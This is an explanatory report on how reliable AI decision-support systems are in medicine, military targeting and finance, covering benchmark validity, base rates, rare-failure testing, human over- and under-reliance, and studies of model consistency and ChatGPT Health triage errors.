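# How reliable AI decision support is under high-stakes pressure

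## What AI decision support is, and what reliability and pressure mean

AI decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Doctors consult it about diagnoses and treatments, military staff use it to find and compare targets, and financial firms use it to price assets and pick trades. Much of the newer software runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Narrower models are also widely used, for example to estimate which hospital patients are likely to deteriorate or to pick out vehicles in drone footage.

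Decision support differs from an autonomous system in that a person makes the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross draws this distinction for weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it, while a decision-support system processes data to help a human decide. How much that human contributes varies widely and depends a good deal on where in the process the decision falls.

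### Where the person decides

A clinician in a busy urgent-care clinic might type a patient's symptoms, the findings and a planned prescription into the record. An LLM running in the background checks the entries and posts a comment when something looks wrong, such as a missing test or an unsuitable drug. The clinician then decides what to do, whether or not they have read the comment. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) reports that Penda Health and OpenAI deployed a background assistant for urgent-care visits in Kenya. In this arrangement, the clinician has usually formed a view before the comment appears and can compare the two.

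A targeting system tends to work in the opposite order. In the US military's Maven Smart System, software labels possible targets in live drone or satellite video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel before ordering the strike. People also validate the labels, but by then the software has already narrowed what they are looking at, and an object without a label may never come up for a decision.

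In finance, people can make the decision at two different points. A model may estimate what a bond or a house is worth, and a trader then decides whether to buy at that price. Or people may set limits in advance (how much to spend, what to buy, when to stop) and let the software place the trades. In the second case, nobody decides on individual trades, so the software counts as decision support only for whoever sets the limits. Large firms have mostly kept people involved in individual trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times.

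### How widely people use it in late 2026

The best figures for medicine come from usage logs. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside the clinician's own specialty, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The researchers did not measure how using the service affected patients.

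Surveys suggest the same but need more careful interpretation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 US physicians used AI professionally, but mostly for documentation and summarising rather than for advice on clinical decisions. Doximity, an online professional network for doctors, reported in November that more than half of US physicians use AI daily, and Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, notes a shift from administrative work towards clinical decisions.

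Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but CSIS extrapolated that number from a claim by Palantir, the main contractor, that users double every six months.

The share of surveyed UK financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Bank's latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found 86% adoption, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. In that survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, which are language models set up to take a series of actions with tools rather than only answer, but just 2% gave them much autonomy. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. Across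 capital markets more broadly, nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production, according to Lyudvig (2026) in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*.

### What a score measures, and what reliability adds

Developers usually compare AI systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers. A system's score is the share of tasks it gets right. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. A system that solves 132 of them scores 80%. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer, looking things up in a database and issuing refunds or changing bookings.

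A test's answer key can be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The same models' measured accuracy was markedly higher on the cleaned set. Test tasks can also differ greatly from the real work. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, nearly half of which used exam-style questions and only 5% of which used real patient data.

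Even a perfect benchmark score measures only accuracy, which is how often a system is right. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs. Suppose two triage assistants each get 90% of cases right. One fails only on infants. The other fails on a random tenth of patients, and on a different tenth if a nurse enters the same cases again. A clinic can avoid the first assistant's failures by not using it for infants, but it can't do the same with the second because it can't predict which patients will be affected.

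Rabanser and colleagues took those four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power, car making and other fields where engineers have long had to certify machines that can kill people. Consistency means that a system behaves the same way each time it runs under identical conditions. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and a minute later 74 is inconsistent, even if its readings average out to the true weight. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs, a standard that language models generally don't meet.

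Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from normal. Engineers want performance to decline gradually, as when good brakes need a longer distance to stop a car on a wet road, rather than suddenly, as with bad brakes that might not stop the car at all. For a language model, the difference in conditions can be as small as a customer writing "end my plan" when the test used "cancel my subscription".

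A system is predictable if its users can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Part of this is calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about 80% of those days. But calibration isn't enough. In a town where it rains on 80% of days, a forecaster could announce 80% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Users also need the system to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination.

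Safety, in the narrow sense used here, concerns how bad the failures are. A lift that falls is less safe than one that sticks between floors, though both have failed. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

They also treat all four dimensions as independent of raw capability. That seems only partly right, because a system that never erred would have no inconsistent outcomes and no failures to grade. In systems that do err, though, capability and reliability can improve at different rates. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Rabanser and colleagues found much larger gains in accuracy than in reliability.

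### Pressure on the person, the model and the organisation

"Pressure" covers several things that need different experiments to study. Pressure on the person making the decision means short time, heavy workload or high personal stakes. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States, some of whom described falling back to the level of their training in a crisis. The researchers connect this with an earlier simulation of a cardiac emergency, in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and recalled less of the case afterwards. Most people have not rehearsed judging whether software is wrong about a patient, so stress would probably impair that judgment, but this inference needs testing on people who receive AI advice.

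Pressure on the model means deadlines, threats, incentives or insistence in its instructions or environment. For example, a user might write that the patient will die without an immediate answer, or might repeat a mistaken diagnosis until the model's answer changes. Such text can change the output because it is part of the model's input, even though software has no physical stress response.

An organisation is under pressure when tempo, staff cuts or competition reduce the time and people available for checking. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The quoted comparison gives no error rate for either cell. A commander could use the staff time saved to review each target more carefully or to handle more targets.

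Checking can also lapse because nobody in the organisation can do it. According to 凤凰网's account of the 2026 British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that financial firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

Difficult conditions often accompany pressure but are separate from it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* notes that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts, because each side keeps changing its tactics to surprise the other. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the cases it meets in use. Opponents in war also deceive the system by tampering with its data or exploiting its weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues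 exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements, so a good result on their tests would not show that a system can withstand them.

Tests also easily miss rare errors. If a system makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 cases, a single pass through 165 randomly drawn cases has about an 85% chance of missing it.

An AI system runs the same program at the end of a night shift as at the start, whether or not the ward is short of nurses. One small technical exception is server load, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the reasons a language model's output can vary between identical requests. Long hours and short deadlines mostly affect the nurse who reads the advice and the hospital that decided how many nurses to employ. "Reliability under pressure" is therefore mostly a property of the software, its user and their institution together, and a test of the software alone can measure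 only part of it.

### Too much trust and too little

A person using AI decision support can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the person's own judgement or other evidence would have shown it to be wrong. Underuse is ignoring or overriding machine advice that was right. A doctor who follows bad advice that nobody could have recognised as bad is not showing automation bias, because better vigilance would not have helped.

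According to the ICRC, automation bias is particularly pronounced under stress, and an officer who launches an attack solely on a system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". Handler describes studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI recommendations even though the errors were detectable, and made worse decisions than they would have without the AI.

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) which programs fall outside the rules for medical devices. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm AGG, interprets the guidance as keeping software for time-critical decisions under those rules, and notes the FDA's warning that clinicians over-rely on software especially when time is short. An analysis in the National Law Review instead concludes that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically made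 time-critical software a device, kept it in at least one place, and will now consider how urgent the decision is together with how automated the software is.

Regulators focus less on underuse, but hurry can cause it too. Hou and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that emergency staff often disregard tools that they do not trust or that seem cumbersome or slow. A general warning to be sceptical may therefore reduce automation bias but increase underuse. To reduce both, users need a way to tell good advice from bad in each case, and the time to apply it.

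Nobody has settled what evidence would justify trusting a given AI system in a given high-stakes decision. Aviation, by contrast, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and long practice in arguing about whether a design meets it. Testing an AI system by observation alone would be slow even against a much looser standard. To show with 95% confidence that it makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 independent decisions in a row without one, all resembling the decisions the system will face in use. Developers also replace their models every few months. A hospital, army or bank that has to choose now must therefore rely on partial evidence, and the main difficulty is knowing how much of it applies to the decision at hand.

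## Theory: why a test score need not predict how decisions turn out

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and a supplier reports 92.5% accuracy. The hospital wants to know how its patients will fare once its doctors have the software. To infer that from the score, it has to assume that the test measured something close to the clinical decision, that the test scans resemble its own, that all errors matter about equally, that the training data didn't include the test answers, and that doctors will follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Any of these assumptions can fail while the reported score stays the same.

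### The test may measure something else

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly, so they write questions and treat the answers as evidence about the trait. Construct validity is the degree to which the answers are good evidence of that trait. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applies this idea, which comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, to language models. For example, a model's score on one set of mathematics problems matters to its users only as evidence of whether it can do mathematics.

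Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of this property, called construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A test can mislead even if every answer in its key is correct. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers.

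Researchers can look for such problems by comparing rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that the ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A buyer who picks the model with the best BBQ accuracy may therefore be picking the best reasoner. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

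When a decision-support system's test score doesn't predict outcomes, the usual reason is that the score measures something easier to count. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases of AI in use, including an algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care. Its designers trained it to predict costs to the insurer. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still passed over sick people whose care had cost little, and it enrolled too few Black patients. The 28 cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the problem is.

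### Cases in use differ from cases in the test

Distribution shift, the mismatch between test data and cases in use, matters because a test score is an average over the mix of cases the tester collected. Suppose a model gets 98% of routine cases right and 60% of unusual ones. On a test with nine routine cases for every unusual one, it scores 94.2%. In a specialist clinic where half the cases are unusual, it gets 79% right.

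A clinic can correct for this kind of shift if the developer publishes accuracy for each type of case, because the clinic can then recalculate the average using its own mix of cases. No such correction works when the link between the evidence and the right answer changes. If an army starts parking its vehicles under a new kind of netting, the model's accuracy on vehicles falls, and nobody can work out from the old data by how much.

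*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a benchmark as a substitute for testing a system on every input under every condition, which is impossible. The substitute works only if it captures enough of the structure of the setting where people will use the system. Otherwise performance drops, by an amount that has to be measured. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, pooled 45 studies of software that detects bleeding inside the skull. The share of bleeds that commercial tools found was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in controlled validation, and 13.4 points lower for epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. Other differences between the studies may explain part of that drop. Performance dropped much more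 for a widely used sepsis model, one of Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases.

### The same software, with fewer true alarms

Even if every scan looks exactly like the scans in the test, alarms can become much less trustworthy simply because the condition is rarer. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves alone. A doctor looking at an alarm needs a different number, the chance that this alarm is right. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people examined. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula:

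PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If half the scans in a test set of 10,000 show bleeding, software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 4,500 of the 5,000 scans with bleeding and raise 250 false alarms on the 5,000 scans without bleeding. So 4,500 of its 4,750 alarms will be right, or about 95%.

In a clinic where 1% of scans show bleeding, the same software would flag 90 of the 100 bleeds in 10,000 scans. It would also raise 495 false alarms on the 9,900 scans without bleeding, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be right.

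Overall accuracy rises from 92.5% in the first setting to about 95% in the second clinic, because the software is slightly more accurate on healthy scans than on bleeds and nearly all of the second clinic's scans are healthy. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate there.

These figures are close to those of real products. Alhasan and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 95.1% for commercial tools. They calculated that roughly 50 to 61% of alarms would be correct among ordinary emergency patients, depending on the type of system, and up to 89% among high-risk trauma patients. When bleeding is rare, the absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm. In the 1% clinic, 99.9% of the scans that the software doesn't flag are free of bleeding.

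People easily confuse a test's sensitivity with its predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86% of men with prostate cancer. The 86% describes men already known to have cancer, so it doesn't mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has it.

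### Errors differ in cost

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. In the 1% clinic, staff deal with 5.5 false alarms for every bleed the software finds. That ratio is probably well worth accepting if an alarm only moves a scan to the top of a radiologist's pile, but it would be indefensible if an alarm were a recommendation to fire on a building.

The general rule is to act when the expected harm from not acting exceeds the expected harm from acting. If p is the probability of a bleed, M the harm from missing one and F the harm from a false alarm, the software should raise an alarm when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a missed bleed is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 2%.

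Accuracy reflects none of this because it counts every error equally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed. System A misses 30 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so it is 96% accurate. System B misses 5 and raises 95 false alarms, so it is 90% accurate. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, A's errors do 610 units of harm and B's do 195, so ranking by accuracy would put the more harmful system first.

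The most accurate model may also be the wrong choice because of how people use it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone, depending on how confident the AI is. Under these assumptions, extra accuracy on cases that the user would solve alone does not improve the joint result. Confident wrong answers do the most damage because the user accepts them.

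### The worst errors may be too rare to show up

If a failure would be catastrophic, its rate has to be very low, and very low rates are hard to establish by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

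*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in a new operation, and credited it to a statistician named Hanley. The rule works well once n is above about 30. By this rule, a perfect score on 1,000 test questions is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000.

The same rule requires 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An emergency department that scans 50 heads a day would take 600 days to reach that number. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. A stricter industrial safety standard, listed by Rabanser and colleagues, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 failure-free trials to show. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target would take three billion failure-free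 flight hours.

The trials also have to be independent and representative, and AI tests often aren't. Asking 300 questions in 100 wordings each produces 30,000 answers, but if the model misunderstands the subject of a question, it will probably fail on many of the wordings. If only 1 in 100 trials has a jammed sensor or an incomplete record, 30,000 trials without a failure include just 300 under that condition, and the bound on the failure rate there is 1%. A developer who replaces the model also has to start counting again, or argue that the new version is similar enough for the old trials to count.

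### Test answers leak into training

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers also circulate. Kearns calls a benchmark contaminated if a model's training data included material from it. The model can then score well by memorising answers. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is c + (1 − c) × a. A model that would get 70% of new questions right therefore scores 79% if it has memorised 30% of the benchmark. A hospital would see 70% accuracy, because the model has not memorised answers to its patients' cases.

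The risk of a leak is greater for old material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Developers can also inflate a score without a leak, for example by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, which is partly due to luck. Kearns cites research finding that developers' selective reporting distorted comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

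Leakage may matter less for choosing between models than for judging how good any of them is. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed how an index built from benchmark scores ranked models (the rank correlation was 0.998). That is reassuring for a buyer who only wants the best model available. But a hospital deciding whether to use any model at all needs to know the actual error rate, and leakage could inflate every model's score without changing the ranking.

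### A person stands between advice and outcome

Better test questions can fix some of these problems, but others depend on what people do with the answers, which no set of questions and answers can capture. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the gap each kind of problem accounts for. They reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) to work out what was wrong with a patient.

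The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. The figure fell to 83% with descriptions written by ordinary users, and to 64% in back-and-forth conversation. When users had to name the condition after talking to the model, they were right 34% of the time. Better tests could have revealed the first 31 points of the drop. The remaining 30 points came from the step between the model's answer and the user's decision. Raman and colleagues warn that how much of the drop each cause explains depends on the order of removing them, and that one trial can't establish general proportions.

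A simple formula helps to see what happens in that last step. Take a task with one right answer, and let a be the AI's accuracy. When the advice is right, the user follows it with probability r. A user who rejects it must choose something else, which is wrong by definition, so this route contributes a × r right answers. When the advice is wrong, the user follows it with probability w and ends up wrong. Otherwise the user rejects it and then finds the right answer with probability h. Joint accuracy is therefore:

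T = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w) × h

With the hypothetical values a = 0.9, r = 0.9, w = 0.5 and h = 0.6, T = 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. The user corrects the AI in 3% of all cases but rejects right advice in 9%, so the two together are right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

Now suppose the user is short of time and accepts more or less whatever appears on the screen, so that r rises to 0.95 and w to 0.9. The same calculation for a weaker AI, with a = 0.6, gives a very different result:

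| AI accuracy | Conditions | Joint accuracy | AI errors corrected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Calm | 84.0% | 3.0% of cases | 5% of cases |
| 90% | Pressure | 86.1% | 0.6% of cases | 9% of cases |
| 60% | Calm | 66.0% | 12.0% of cases | 20% of cases |
| 60% | Pressure | 59.4% | 2.4% of cases | 36% of cases |

With the better AI, pressure raises joint accuracy even though the user almost stops catching errors. With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour lowers joint accuracy by 6.6 points. For these values of r, w and h, pressure makes no difference to joint accuracy when the AI is right about 83% of the time. An organisation that tested the pair only on easy cases could conclude that pressure does no harm, and then face cases on which the AI is right 60% of the time.

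Even the favourable result can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. With the 90% AI, pressure cuts the share of cases in which the user rejects right advice from 9% to 4.5%, but raises the share in which the user follows wrong advice from 5% to 9%. If following wrong advice is more than about one and a half times as harmful as the other errors, the hurried user does more harm overall despite being right more often. In a strike decision, where wrongly attacking may be far worse than wrongly waiting, the ratio could easily be higher.

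The formula also shows why records of how often staff accept advice are not enough. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through a case in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. If they reject only incorrect recommendations, they are right in every case, but if they reject only correct ones, they are right in just a third. An auditor has to measure r and w separately, which requires knowing afterwards which advice was right.

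Users can have bad values of r and w because they are mistaken about how often the AI is right, or because they fail to make the best choice given what they can see in the case at hand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two faults. Publishing the AI's accuracy may correct the mistaken belief, but it does little for a user who can't tell good advice from bad and whose r and w are therefore nearly equal. In the example, pressure shrinks the difference between r and w from 0.4 to 0.05.

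Real values of w vary widely. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a question-answering experiment, wrong advice misled people in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, though the figure passed 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases with an AI caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either the people or the AI alone. So w need not be 0.5, and the joint result can be better than the AI's own.

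h can differ from how well people do unaided, so measuring the AI and the people separately is not enough to calculate the joint result. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which nursing students and nurses judged intensive-care cases with an AI warning tool. The tool did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. When they saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. The wrong advice had apparently changed how they read the evidence, so they failed to correct the AI's errors even on cases they could judge well alone.

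### Will better models close the gap?

The problem might still fade as models improve, even if every argument above is correct. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones, which suggests that the scores reflect something general that should carry over to real work. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation on four benchmarks designed to resemble paid professional work or multi-step tool use.

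This general factor may have weakened. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after models specialised in reasoning arrived. The later group contained just four models, though, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

A more capable model could also improve every part of the joint-accuracy formula. It makes fewer errors, so a rises. It can persuade a sceptical doctor by explaining its advice, which raises r, and flag uncertain advice, which lowers w. It might even raise h by showing the user what else to consider. Better models should also ask patients for missing details and cope better with unfamiliar cases. If a = 0.99 and r = 0.95, joint accuracy is at least 94% whatever the user does with wrong advice. This argument is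 probably right for many everyday decisions.

However, the correlations support it less than they seem to. They show that a model that scores higher than others on one test tends to do so on other tests, but such a model can still be too unreliable for a given job. About half of the variation in Zhu's general factor is associated with release date, so much of the agreement between tests reflects newer models being better in general. The correlations are also all between one test and another. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the relation between academic scores and practical usefulness as largely unmapped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions models that made more errors than others with similar benchmark scores.

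The correlations are also weakest among safety tests, where high-stakes users most need them. Desai and colleagues found that scores on capability tests correlated with each other almost regardless of what the tests were meant to measure, while scores on tests of the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. A high general score is therefore better evidence that a model is capable than that it is safe.

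How often people follow wrong advice depends not only on the model's capability but partly on their workload, training and trust, and trust tends to grow as errors become rarer. Suppose a better model halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, and users respond by following wrong advice 90% of the time instead of 50%. The share of cases in which users act on wrong advice then falls only from 5% to 4.5%. The combined accuracy of person and model still improves if users also accept more of the right advice, but users are a much weaker safeguard because they now reject only 10% of wrong advice.

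When only 1% of cases are positive, software with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.95% for 95% of its alarms to be right. That is about a hundredth of the false alarms in the earlier example. A better model may achieve this if the scan contains enough information, but no model can recover what a blurred image or an incomplete record leaves out. In war and in markets, opponents also get better models and use them to change the conditions their rivals' models face. It is up to people to decide how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm, or a dead civilian than an escaped enemy.

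Greater capability doesn't reduce the evidence needed either. Raman and colleagues reply to the optimists that a high-stakes system needs proper evaluation however capable it is. The gap may still shrink as predicted, but someone has to check. The 3/n bound depends only on the number of trials, so by counting alone even a flawless model would need the same 30,000 clean trials.

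## Repeating and rewording the tests: how stable the models' answers are

A cheap way to check how far to trust a score is to run the test again, either as it was or with a change that shouldn't affect the answers, such as different phrasing. Neither check needs real patients or real money, and a hospital or bank can repeat both whenever a supplier updates the model.

### Five runs of the same task

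Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each model worked as an agent and attempted every task five times, covering GAIA's 165 tasks and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that contain no errors. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero wherever that setting was available.

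They then ran the tasks under altered conditions. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same content. In another run, each of an agent's tool calls had a 20% chance of hitting a fault, usually a timeout or a server error. In a third, data arrived in an unfamiliar format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

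To measure how consistent the results were, let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task with p = 0.9 contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and a task with p = 0.5 contributes 0. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy beside it. Using only five runs also somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time by chance has an expected score of 0.2 instead of 0, because its success rate over five runs will differ from 0.5. The same effect compresses every model's expected score into the range from 0.2 to 1, which shrinks the differences between models but doesn't reverse them.

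Two other common summaries of repeated runs are the chance of succeeding at least once in k independent runs, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time, pᵏ, where p is the chance of success on a single run. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, an agent is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only about a 0.43 chance of succeeding all eight times. The first measure is relevant to a programmer who can try eight versions of a program and keep one that works, while the second is relevant to a clinic that depends on the answer every time.

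The figure of 0.43 assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 90% on the stricter measure, which requires success in all eight runs. A system with an average accuracy of 90% can therefore score anywhere from 43% to 90% on that measure, and only repeated runs can show where it falls.

### What improved in two years

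Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and outcome consistency stayed low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

Over the 24 months, calibration improved noticeably, and so did compliance with rules such as checking a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The models' confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, recent models are therefore better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better at indicating which answers a user should check. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was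 nearly useless for identifying failures, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

Tool faults did little harm to most agents, but the faults were mild. Based on the recovery rates that Rabanser and colleagues report, nine in ten faults cleared within three attempts, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most leading models coped with it on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

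This is good evidence that accuracy and consistency don't always go together, but weaker evidence about how reliable a model would be in any particular hospital or bank. Neither benchmark contains clinical, military or investment decisions, and in a set of 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give different results. They also caution that testing at a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency users would get, and that a language model judged the rule violations. Their published results don't cover the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families.

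### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as cost or transport made it harder to get care. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently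 set the right level for each case.

In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health judged the case less urgent than it was (under-triage), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It made the opposite mistake in 65% of clearly nonurgent cases, usually by recommending an appointment to someone who could have stayed at home.

The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For asthma, the under-triage rate was 94% when the vignette described symptoms alone and 81% when it included measurements. For ketoacidosis, the rates were zero and 31%. The average of 52% therefore doesn't describe any of the four cases well. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health didn't under-triage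 any of them in 128 responses. Including those responses would have lowered the headline figure to 17%.

In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. This effect is less alarming than it may sound, because only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, 30 of the 32 shifts with reassurance stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and reassurance had no significant effect in clear cases.

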